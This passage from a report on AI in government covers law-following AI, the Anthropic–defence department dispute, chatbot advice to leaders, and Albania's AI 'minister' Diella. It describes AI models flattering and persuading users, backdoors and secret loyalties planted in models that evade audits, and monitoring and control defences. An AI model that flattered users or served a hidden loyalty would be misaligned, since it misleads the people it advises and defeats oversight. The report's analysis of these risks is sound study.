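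### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If AI takes over officials' work, developers could train it to refuse some orders, as people do. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose this in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings, especially government, should refuse to act illegally even when the people they work for insist. The agents would have to follow at least core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The law would impose these duties on them directly, much as it does on companies, without necessarily giving them rights.

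Earlier scholars imagined translating laws into computer code, which works for a speed limit but not for a ban on "unreasonable" searches. O'Keefe and his co-authors note that current models can already read and reason about laws in ordinary language. That makes the proposal feasible, but a model still has to decide hard cases, such as whether to obey an order that government lawyers call lawful when most outside experts disagree. A leader who controls those lawyers could get around a model that always defers to them, but a model that never defers would overrule officials whose job is to interpret the law. The model could pause in such cases until a court or another independent body decides, though this will not work in an emergency that lasts minutes.

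Two leading developers have published relevant rules. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, absolutely forbids them to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. In less extreme cases, Claude is to consider whether someone is gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly. Anthropic explains that illegitimate seizures of power used to need many people's cooperation, and that it wants Claude's refusals to provide a similar check, including on Anthropic itself. However, the constitution covers Anthropic's general-access models, and it says some specialised models may not fully fit it.

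OpenAI's Model Spec addresses the subject less directly. The December 2025 version tells models not to take illegal actions. It also rules out using them to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance, or erode participation in civic processes.

Neither company wants its models to report people to the authorities on their own initiative. Anthropic says it does not yet trust Claude's judgement enough for that, and OpenAI does not want its models to act as enforcers of the law. This caution is sensible. If government staff gave AI systems 10 million tasks a day and the systems wrongly reported one in 10,000, overseers would get 1,000 false alarms daily. But it also means that the systems can only refuse an improper order, whereas an honest official could also report it. If one model refuses, the leader can try another, and nobody else need find out.

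### Do refusals give companies a veto?

Companies train these models, so critics object that refusals let unelected executives overrule an elected government. The question became practical in 2026, when Anthropic and the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, fell out over how the military could use Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which neither side disputes.

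Defence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote existing surveillance law.

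On 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power over" the department. He gave the company three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he might declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use emergency legislation to force it to comply. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk.

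Two courts have since reached different results under different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that one of the two designations was illegal. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge read the law as requiring malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case,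 and the government opposed the request on 18 November.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he objects to a supplier of essential technology that "reserves control over lawful military uses". An army can't plan an operation around software that may refuse halfway through, and voters have no say in who runs Anthropic.

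Anthropic's two restrictions gave it less power than the word "veto" suggests. Judge Lin found that they existed only in the contract. Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see how the department used Claude, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. A company that declines a sale leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. But if the government can easily do so, one company's refusal does little to protect the public. Refusal becomes an effective check only when all the leading suppliers refuse the same thing, which does resemble a veto.

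The dispute is a poor test of law-following AI, because both restrictions applied even to lawful uses. In principle, a system that refused only illegal orders would satisfy a demand for "all lawful uses". It would also answer much of the democratic objection, since legislatures and courts would set the limits instead of companies. But it would permit whatever the law permits, which is what worried Anthropic about surveillance.

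Agencies could still cite the appeals court's reasoning to justify excluding law-following AI for refusing illegal orders, although the court didn't say they may. The majority relied on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and on the department's fear that the company might stop Claude from doing tasks the department considered authorised. Any developer of law-following AI also trains restrictions into its model, and a department that gives an unlawful order will often consider it authorised.

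The episode also weakens the claim in *AI-enabled coups* that suppliers' terms are hard for a government to remove. The US government did not get Anthropic to change its terms, but it threatened to compel the company and then excluded it, which gives other suppliers a reason to agree to the government's terms in advance. Anthropic argues that the appeals court's ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing the department's demands. A legislature could require every AI system that does officials' work to refuse clearly illegal orders, and forbid agencies to punish suppliers for complying with that requirement. Companies would then have less power to set their own limits, and a president would gain less by looking for a more obedient supplier. In the United States, however, the president could veto such a law.

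## AI advice to leaders and elected representatives

Several leaders with full human staffs also ask chatbots for advice. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used tools such as ChatGPT for a "second opinion" on policy (Thanh Danh, 2025, *AI in government?*). Before taking office, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, said he relied on ChatGPT more than on his aides for research (The Business Times, *AI won't replace the president. It might govern our decisions*). Legislators often have few aides to ask. The Economist (2026) cites a survey in which 44 percent of US state legislative staff used AI in their work in 2025, up from 20 percent in 2024.

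### From question to decision

In October 2026, critics said Lee's plan to invite the heads of two investigative agencies to a Cabinet meeting could weaken the agencies' independence. Lee asked Google's Gemini about the matter and published its answer, which supported him. The Korea Times' *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) reports that an opposition legislator, Na Kyung-won, accused him of framing the question to get a favourable reply. Lee's office said he had used Gemini to verify legal facts, not to make a decision.

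Whoever words the question influences the AI's advice. "May the president invite them?" and "What could go wrong if he does?" call for different answers, though both could be entirely true. The advice also depends on which model is used and what standing instructions its developer or the leader's office has given it. The leader may never read those instructions. Even the same model can answer the same question differently at different times.

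A leader who asks a chatbot for advice sees a single fluent answer, containing only the options the model included. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, points out that the sources a chatbot lists may not be the ones behind its answer, though a reader with time can still check them. Leaders who skip that check can embarrass themselves. In 2025 Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, gave a speech containing a quotation that ChatGPT had invented, and had to apologise to the journalist she had credited with it. AI advice can also reach leaders who never asked for it. In November 2026 Downing Street admitted that an aide had sought ChatGPT's feedback on a speech for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, but said nobody used the suggestions (EconoTimes, *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft*, 2026).

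Outsiders may find it hard to inspect a leader's exchange with a chatbot afterwards. *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) quotes a report in Time that President Trump spent hours in December 2025 questioning Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company, while Musk was visiting him. Trump asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was there, Grok answered that many would probably celebrate. US forces seized Maduro the next month, people celebrated, and Trump reportedly concluded that Grok was ingenious. One correct forecast is poor evidence of that, because a chatbot that always predicted what its user hoped for would also have been right.

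A legislature can question a human adviser about what he told the president. The adviser can also resign in protest, and he may lose his reputation over bad advice. A chatbot cannot testify and has no career to lose. But human advisers can forget or lie about what they said, while a chat transcript, if somebody keeps it, records both sides of the conversation word for word.

### Flattery

Human advisers flatter leaders too, but AI may do it more. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. In one set of cases, where members of an online forum had agreed that the person asking was in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51 percent of the time.

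Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people. Participants who got flattering replies about a personal conflict became surer that they were right and less willing to apologise or make amends. In the most realistic experiment, where people discussed a conflict from their own lives, those who talked to a flattering model were 10 percent less willing to do so than those who talked to a less flattering one. Participants still rated the flattering replies as better advice.

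Other experiments found that flattery changed decisions little. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants divided a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, others with another participant or with nobody. ChatGPT endorsed the person's plan in 87 percent of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47 percent. Average donations were £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

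When it was asked the question directly, the same model gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversations where it named a sum, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. Testing a model on its own may therefore reveal little about what it will tell a president who has already hinted at his preference.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, studied 30 kinds of decision with 1,500 people. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for their initial leaning than against it, but people who talked to it moved away from that leaning on average. Of the experts surveyed, 82 percent had not expected this. The most likely explanation is that the chatbot also supplied facts people had overlooked, since it made them more accurate on tasks with a right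 answer. Prompting it to flatter more weakened this benefit.

These results are reassuring about a minister choosing between two pension formulas, but less so about a president in a dispute with a court. The president's dispute is more like the personal conflicts that Cheng and colleagues studied, because he is a party to it and wants to hear that he is right.

The study whose participants most resemble leaders had less encouraging results. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia and then consult either ChatGPT or their peers. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and less accurate, while those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate. But the study covered only one company's share price, and the optimistic forecasts could have been more accurate if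 the market had moved differently.

Theory suggests that flattery by AI advisers does the most harm to poorly informed leaders. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI adviser designed to be accurate and to please the user. The adviser tilts its political advice toward what the user would like to believe. A user who expects this can allow for the tilt but still learns less, because the advice also responds less to the facts. Better-informed users get less tilted advice in the model, so a leader who has replaced knowledgeable staff with AI may get worse advice from it than one who kept them.

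### Persuasion

A biased adviser may also try to change a leader's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, and rated it again. The table shows how much further their ratings moved than those of people who had chatted about something unrelated.

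| Persuader | Average shift in points |
| --- | --- |
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, and both kinds persuaded them about equally well.

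In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI system raised the average gift by 21 pence, while talking to professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. When the researchers offered a new chance to donate after about four and a half months, they could no longer detect any effect on giving. This decline matters more for an election campaign than for advice to a leader, who may sign an order before the effect fades.

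An earlier study, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), found no such advantage. Among its 5,267 participants, a chatbot was no more persuasive than a 30-to-60-second campaign video. The two studies used different models, instructions and human opponents, so they can't show how much of the change came from better AI.

### Do leaders respond like other people?

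Almost all these participants were ordinary people recruited online. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer reviewed 162 comparisons in which politicians or other elites and members of the public took part in the same experiment. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports that more than 98 percent of the effects went in the same direction in both groups, and almost 90 percent did not differ detectably in size. Other studies have found larger gaps between elites and the public on nuclear weapons.

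This supports a cautious assumption that leaders are not immune to flattery or persuasion. It doesn't show that they are as susceptible as other people, because experiments on elites are often small and can miss real differences. Leaders also know more about their subject than a survey participant and can ask experts to check an answer. But they may have spent years among people who agree with them, and their decisions are valuable enough that someone might tamper with the tools they use.

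### When better results reveal less

Suppose AI advice saves weak leaders from their worst mistakes. In the earlier Bayes example, good leaders had a good term 80 percent of the time and bad leaders 40 percent. The right-hand column below keeps good leaders at 80 percent but assumes AI support raises bad leaders to 75 percent. These figures are illustrative.

| | Without AI support | With AI support |
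| --- | --- | --- |
| First terms that go well | 60% | 78% |
| Chance that the leader is good after a good term | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Chance that the leader is good after a bad term | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Good leaders per 100 after one election | 60 | 51 |

Voters get better results but learn very little about who governs them. They would need to see 11 good terms in a row to learn as much as they did before from one. This would be acceptable if only results mattered, but a leader with bad motives can deliver growth while weakening the courts, and more such leaders now stay in office. If AI support then fails in a crisis, bad leaders perform as badly as before, and voters have had little chance to replace them.

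The effect depends on AI helping weak leaders more than strong ones. Conlon and Schwardmann cite some studies in which AI narrowed differences between people and others in which it widened them. If AI raised good leaders' chance of a good term to 95 percent and left bad leaders' chance at 40 percent, one good term would move the probability that a leader is good to 70 percent.

Where AI narrows the gap between good and bad leaders' results, voters need evidence that AI cannot easily improve. They could look at how a leader treats critics, whether he obeys court rulings that hurt him, and what auditors and former colleagues report. Live questioning without notes would show what he understands himself. If 80 percent of good leaders and 40 percent of bad ones pass an independent audit of their conduct, a good term and a clean audit together would raise the chance that the leader is good to 0.68,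 about the same as a good term alone used to. Records of the questions a leader put to AI would also help, because they might show whether he asked if a plan was lawful or how to hide it.

### Letters that nobody wrote

Legislators need to know what their constituents want, and letters used to be useful evidence because writing one took effort. The New Republic's *Here's What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians* describes a 2020 experiment in which the Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether AI could imitate such letters. They sent about 35,000 emails on six issues to some 7,200 US state legislators. People wrote some of the emails, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the rest. Legislators answered both kinds equally often on three issues, but on the other three they answered the AI emails less often, by an average of about two percentage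 points.

Much better models have since become cheap, and some of the staff who read the letters now use AI too. Suppose 300 constituents write about a bill, 120 in favour and 180 against. If a lobby group adds 400 AI letters in favour under invented names, support appears to rise from 40 to 74 percent. An office can check that each sender exists, but this won't reveal how strongly a real person feels about the bill if their letter took one click to send. If legislators respond by ignoring email, they will hear mostly from people with the time or money to meet them.

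Politicians can also use AI to change what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models a governing elite that needs majority support and can pay to shift public opinion. In this model, opinion polarises faster as AI makes persuasion cheaper. Politicians who represent these voters are then partly following preferences they helped to create.

### Consulting voters and predicting their views

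AI can also help politicians listen to voters. The engineer Takahiro Anno ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar that answered about 8,600 questions from voters. He later founded a party, Team Mirai, and won a seat in Japan's parliament. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, cite the party as an example of politicians building their own AI tools to engage with voters. They argue that AI gives representatives more power if it helps them express their own principles and hear from more constituents, and less if it merely writes party leaders' wishes into bills. The number of questions shows that many people wanted to talk, but not whether any policy changed. Whoever summarizes thousands of comments also has a lot of influence over which complaints look common.

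Some researchers would go further and give each citizen an AI delegate, a program that predicts how that person would vote on every bill. The physicist César Hidalgo proposed this in 2018. In 2024 he and two colleagues trained models on choices Brazilians made between policies proposed by the two main presidential candidates. The models correctly predicted 69 to 76 percent of choices left out of the training data, and were more accurate for liberal and university-educated participants.

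Joon Sung Park and colleagues built similar agents from two-hour interviews with about 1,000 Americans. The agents correctly predicted 69 percent of the interviewees' answers to a long-running social survey. When the interviewees retook the survey two weeks later, they gave the same answer 81 percent of the time.

Random errors would matter little in a national vote, but errors that are more common on one side could change the result. If 52 percent of citizens support a bill and the delegates are right about 75 percent of both supporters and opponents, the predicted vote is 51 percent in favour. If they are right about 70 percent of supporters and 80 percent of opponents, the prediction falls to 46 percent and the bill fails, although average accuracy is still about 75 percent.

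Chatbots have given voters advice that wrongly favors particular parties. Before the 2025 Dutch election, popular chatbots recommended two of 15 parties far too often, according to Tech Policy Press' *Chatbot voting advice could help and harm voters*. For Japan's February 2026 election, five models from three companies recommended the Communist Party to most left-leaning voter profiles. Miyazaki and Hall, who ran that test, think the information the models could retrieve may have mattered as much as their training.

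Even an accurate AI delegate would only predict what people think now, whereas a human representative can hear the debate and change their mind. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that people surveyed in the UK and Japan accepted AI as a tool for members of parliament but strongly resisted letting it make democratic decisions.

### Safeguards

After the report about Grok, two senior Democrats in the US House, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, demanded that the White House keep all official exchanges with chatbots. They argue that the Presidential Records Act covers both questions and answers, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Трамп может советоваться с ИИ по важным политическим решениям*. The White House replied that it keeps everything the law requires. A useful record would also include the model version, its instructions and any attached documents.

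An auditor who has the records of a leader's conversations with an AI model can ask the model the same question again, changing only the opinion the user seems to hold. If the advice changes too, the model is flattering the user. This test is impossible with a human adviser, but it depends on the records being kept. A leader can avoid leaving records by using a private phone, and can sometimes remove the official who keeps them. In February 2025, Trump dismissed the head of the National Archives, which preserves presidential records.

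Consulting a second, independent model may catch an invented quotation, but it gives less protection against errors that models share, as the Japanese test shows. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an experiment with 69 people in which participants who received forecasts from two AI sources gave their own first judgement about a third of the weight. At that weighting, someone whose first estimate was correct would end up about 20 percent too high if both sources were 30 percent too high. Asking a person whose job is to disagree is probably more useful than asking a third model.

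**Disclosure.** Lee's openness let his opponents examine how he had used Gemini, but it also brought him criticism. Trump partly avoided such criticism by telling reporters who asked how he used AI, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." Voluntary disclosure therefore puts the more open leader at a disadvantage, which is a reason to require it by law. Telling leaders that their advice comes from AI is unlikely to protect them from flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had the same effect whether participants thought a person or an AI system had written the reply.

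A named official could sign each piece of AI advice that reaches a leader, confirm that someone had checked the sources, and answer for it before a legislature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice seems to vary with how accountable they are. But a signature means little if there is no time to check the advice, and the official who signs may then only be there to take the blame. At ten minutes per claim, verifying the 37 claims in one conversation from Hackenburg and colleagues' study would take more than six hours. Offices that want the advice properly checked will have to ask AI for shorter answers or employ more people to read them.

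## AI systems that hold a public office

Leaders who consult AI keep their offices and, at least formally, make their own decisions. In September 2025 Albania went further and became the first country to give an AI system a cabinet title. The stated task of the system, Diella, is to rid public procurement of corruption. It seems to have decided almost nothing so far, but the attempt has raised questions about how anyone could appoint a program to an office, hold somebody responsible for it or remove it.

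### What Diella is and does

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the Albanian government's public services website, e-Albania. After Socialist prime minister Edi Rama won a fourth term that year, a presidential decree authorised him to create an AI-based virtual ministry, according to Kosovo 2.0's *Diella* (2025). He gave the ministerial post to Diella, and parliament approved his cabinet on 18 September.

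Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, conditions a program can hardly meet. Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*, a law firm's note, describes the appointment of the AI program Diella as symbolic for that reason. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) gives Diella's title as minister of state for artificial intelligence and says it has no building, staff or budget of its own. The government never named a person who is legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who should be.

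Rama's case for Diella starts from Albania's goal of joining the European Union by 2030 and the European Commission's regular criticism of Albanian procurement. He calls Albania "a country of cousins", where everybody knows somebody and fair dealing is difficult. El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* reports his argument that friendship and fear of reprisals don't influence technology. This is a serious argument in a country of 2.3 million people, where an official who assesses bids may well know one of the bidders or one of their relatives.

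Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) quotes Rama's promise that tenders would become "100 percent free from corruption". But he also said that the government was giving Diella responsibility only for processing data quickly, not for final decisions. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because if people still make the final decisions, they can still favor their relatives.

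A year after the appointment, the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network concluded that Diella's role in public tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, the head of the procurement agency, told the network that the project was "still in development" and that officials had only just finished writing the technical specifications. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told the German broadcaster DW that there was no public evidence of an autonomous decision-maker.

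In practice Diella helps people obtain documents. 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reports that in a video message in November 2026, the government claimed more than 3 million interactions and over 160,000 documents since the launch, but still described the transformation of procurement as a future task. Kokonozi's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* (2026) reports that Rama also announced a second virtual assistant that month, Gjoni, for procurement. Nobody has yet shown that either system has awarded or stopped a contract.

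### The investigation of the agency that built it

The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, and still runs it. The agency reports directly to the prime minister, according to Nicole Anliker in the Neue Zürcher Zeitung. In December 2025 its director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, were placed under house arrest. SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, announced this on 16 December, according to Tirana Times.

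The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, published its own investigation of the case in August 2026. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) and 24 Orë's *OCCRP* report its findings. Prosecutors allege that the agency's leaders rigged tenders for a criminal group and that the kickbacks included wine boxes filled with cash. They also suspect the group of kidnapping a technology entrepreneur, Gerond Meçe, in August 2025. Meçe said his captors put a hood over his head and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew his company's complaints against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders.

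These are accusations. The authorities ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and cash, and prosecutors charged the two officials and two owners of technology companies. At the time of OCCRP's report, however, prosecutors had indicted nobody and no court had convicted anyone. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella for fraud. In December 2025, the speaker of Russia's lower house repeated a story about an AI minister caught stealing, but the story came from a Croatian satirical website.

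The inquiry has since widened. On 26 August police arrested Ergys Agasi, the businessman whom prosecutors regard as the group's leader. Tv Klan's *Apeli i GJKKO-së lë në fuqi masën "arrest në shtëpi"* (2026) reports that prosecutors accuse Vlora Hyseni, a former head of the state intelligence service, of using secret information to help him flee, and that an appeals court refused in November to release her from house arrest. Radio Nacional's *E akuzuar si pjesë e grupit kriminal në AKSHI* reports that Delibashi left house arrest in March. Karçanaj now only has to report to the prosecutors.

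If the allegations are true, an AI system in Diella's place that scored bids impartially would have missed much of the corruption. Albeu's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj, paraqitet në SPAK për dosjen e tenderave* reports that prosecutors suspect officials of favouring companies by writing unlawful criteria into tenders, and others of intimidating rival bidders into dropping their appeals. A program that applies rigged criteria impartially will still choose the favoured firm. It also has no information about why a competitor withdrew an appeal.

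Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País that it was too early to judge Diella. He also pointed out, in a January 2026 New York Times report reposted by Alfapress, that the government had not interfered with the investigation. That counts in the government's favour, and it also means that the check that has operated in Albania so far is a team of human prosecutors whom the prime minister does not control.

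### The Emirates' cabinet adviser and AI candidates

The United Arab Emirates gave AI a less senior title but possibly more influence. In June 2025 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a "National AI System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026 and would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. It would analyse decisions as the cabinet takes them and give technical advice. This is AI support, since ministers still decide. But the cabinet meets in private, so outsiders can't tell how often ministers follow the advice or whether anyone checks it.

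So far, AI candidates have been people who promise to follow a program's output. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood as "AI Steve". He planned to sit in parliament himself and vote according to the views a chatbot collected from voters. He received 179 votes. Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, in the same year and promised to leave the decisions to a chatbot called VIC. He won about 3 percent of the vote.

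If either man had won, he would have held the office himself, and no law would have obliged him to keep his promise. Miller's chatbot, VIC, used an OpenAI model, and OpenAI said it had acted against the chatbot for breaking its rules on political campaigning. If a mayor did defer to such a system, the city could lose its decision-maker because a company enforced its terms of service.

### What it means to appoint a program

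A program has no career or freedom to lose, so nobody can hold it accountable in Fearon's sense. Its developers can retrain it after a bad decision, but that is closer to repair than punishment, and nobody should rely on the prospect of retraining to keep it honest. Sanctions therefore have to fall on people, and selection has to happen before the system starts work.

In some respects a program is easier to vet than a person. Examiners can test it on a thousand past tenders before it handles a real one. They can also submit the same bid twice, changing only the owner's surname, and see whether the score changes. Human candidates would not agree to this much testing, and any who did would guess its purpose.

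Examiners have to know what they are appointing. A system that assesses tenders has several parts, and different people can change each of them.

| Part | Who can change it | What a change could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model | The company that supplies it | Interpret an ambiguous bid differently |
| Instructions and scoring weights | The agency that runs the system | Make a different bidder win |
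| Company registers and price data | The offices that keep them | Make a barred firm look eligible |
| Final approval | The official who receives the result | Override the system for a friend |

A small change in how a system scores bids can change which firm wins. Suppose the system gives each bid a score out of 100 for price and another for quality, then counts price for 60 percent of the total. Firm A scores 90 on price and 70 on quality, and firm B scores 75 and 95. B wins by 83 points to 82. If somebody raises the weight of price to 65 percent, A wins by 83 to 82. Both weights are defensible, so a person who knows the bids can pick the winner by choosing the weight.

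For this reason, the people who can change the system hold much of the power of the office. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, told the EFE news agency that a specific, named person should be legally responsible for whatever Diella decides. That would give a court someone to punish, but it would be fair only if that person could also inspect the system and refuse to put a new version into use. Otherwise, the person could be blamed for changes other people made.

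### Replacement by update

A new version of a program can replace the old one overnight under the same name, whereas when a human minister leaves, the public hears about it and parliament can question the successor. The Albanian government had been running version 4.0 of Diella for 17 days by the time of its video message in November 2026. The new version lets people ask for a document in ordinary language instead of looking for the right form, probably a welcome change. But version 4.0 did not exist when parliament approved the cabinet in September 2025, so parliament could not have considered it.

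If Diella assessed tenders, an update of the same kind could change who wins them. One remedy is to treat a major update as a new appointment. The agency would run the old and new versions on the same past tenders, publish every case in which the winner changed, and wait for an outside body's approval. If an update changed one decision in a hundred, a random sample of 300 tenders would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one changed decision.

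Waiting is risky, because some updates repair security holes that criminals are already using. A workable rule could let urgent repairs through at once and have the outside body review them within days. The agency would then be tempted to call every update urgent, much as governments stretch emergency powers, so the outside body should also decide which updates count as urgent.

### Removal needs somebody to take over

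A government can switch off an AI system in seconds without raising any question of unfair dismissal, but someone still has to do the work. Suppose 40 officials used to assess 400 tenders a month, and the government kept only four of them after automating the work. If a court then ordered the system off, the four could assess 40 tenders a month, and the backlog would grow by 360 each month. Hospitals and road crews would soon be waiting for supplies, and the court would be under pressure to allow the system back on.

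Germany's parliament can dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor. Even if no law requires it, a government in practice also needs a replacement ready before it can remove an AI system that assesses tenders. It could prepare one by having people assess a random tenth of tenders at all times, which would keep their skills in use and provide human decisions to compare with the system's. But a tenth of the old staff can't suddenly do all the work, so the government also needs a list of purchases that cannot wait and a way to borrow staff from elsewhere. It should test both by switching the system off for a few days.

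Going back to an earlier version of the AI system is often quicker than returning to human staff. This works for a faulty update if the supplier still offers the old model, but not for a fault that has been there from the start.

Someone outside the agency also needs the practical means to turn the system off. A court order achieves little if everyone who has the passwords works for the leader the order is meant to restrain.

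### Secret loyalties

Vetting assumes that a system will behave in office as it did in the tests. A secret loyalty to one party would break this assumption. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish secret loyalties from two simpler kinds of tampering: a general political bias, which standard tests can find fairly easily, and a backdoor, which makes the system misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, such as a certain phrase. A system with a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger, because it would pursue its beneficiary's interests wherever it found an opportunity. Banerjee and Aarne thought models were not yet capable of this but might be soon.

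Conventional software follows instructions that programmers wrote and others can read. A language model learns its behaviour from vast amounts of text, so an inspector cannot find tampering by reading code. Tampering may not take much text. Banerjee and Aarne cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of very different sizes. Those backdoors were simple, and planting a broad loyalty would presumably be harder.

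Ordinary tests can miss a loyalty because they only show what a system does in the situations the testers thought of. Suppose a procurement system favours one company, but only for a type of contract that makes up one tender in 5,000. A test on 1,000 random tenders has an 18 percent chance of including at least one such contract. Even then, if the favoured company wins by a point or two, the result looks like any other close decision.

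Testers who suspect a particular company can put its name on other firms' old bids and see whether the scores change. But they have to guess the beneficiary first, and it might be a subsidiary they have never heard of. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) reports experimental evidence that auditors who can only question a model usually fail to detect a narrow secret loyalty, especially if they don't know whom it serves.

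No one has publicly shown that any government's AI system has a secret loyalty, but this is weak reassurance because such loyalties could exist without anyone being able to find them.

### Four layers of defence

Since no single test is reliable, Banerjee and Aarne recommend combining four kinds of protection.

1. **Infrastructure security** keeps attackers away from the computers on which developers train and run the model. It includes strict control of access, logs that nobody can alter, and programmes to detect disloyal employees.
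2. **Data auditing** filters the training material for planted text and records where each part of it came from.
3. **Model auditing** tests the finished system's behaviour and also searches its internal workings for signs of tampering.
4. **AI control** assumes that the other three may have failed. Monitors watch the system while it works and block suspicious actions.

The fourth layer is probably the easiest to start with for a procurement system. The government could cap the value of contracts that the system may award alone, and send any award to an official if one company wins unusually often. These limits would work whether bad awards came from a secret loyalty, a bribed technician or a mistake, but they would also slow down some honest awards.

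The other layers need access that a buyer of AI rarely has. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, describes an experiment in which several teams looked for a hidden goal that researchers had planted in a model. The teams that found it had the model's parameters and training data, while the team that could only question the model failed. A government that rents a commercial model normally gets neither the parameters nor the data, so it depends on the supplier's own checks unless the contract gives auditors access.

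Banerjee and Aarne think all four layers are badly underdeveloped and doubt that companies will pay for them without outside pressure. They want the US government to organise mock attacks on AI developers, publish voluntary security standards, set up a centre where developers and security agencies can share warnings, and fund research.

### Who should check the executive's own AI

Those proposals rely on intelligence agencies, the standards institute, the Department of Homeland Security and defence research agencies, all of which belong to the executive branch. The Foundation for American Innovation, which otherwise builds on Banerjee and Aarne's work, sees a conflict of interest. Executive agencies have strong reasons to look for a model that secretly serves China or its own developer, but much less reason to look for one that serves the president, and anyone who found one would be reporting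 it to the president's appointees.

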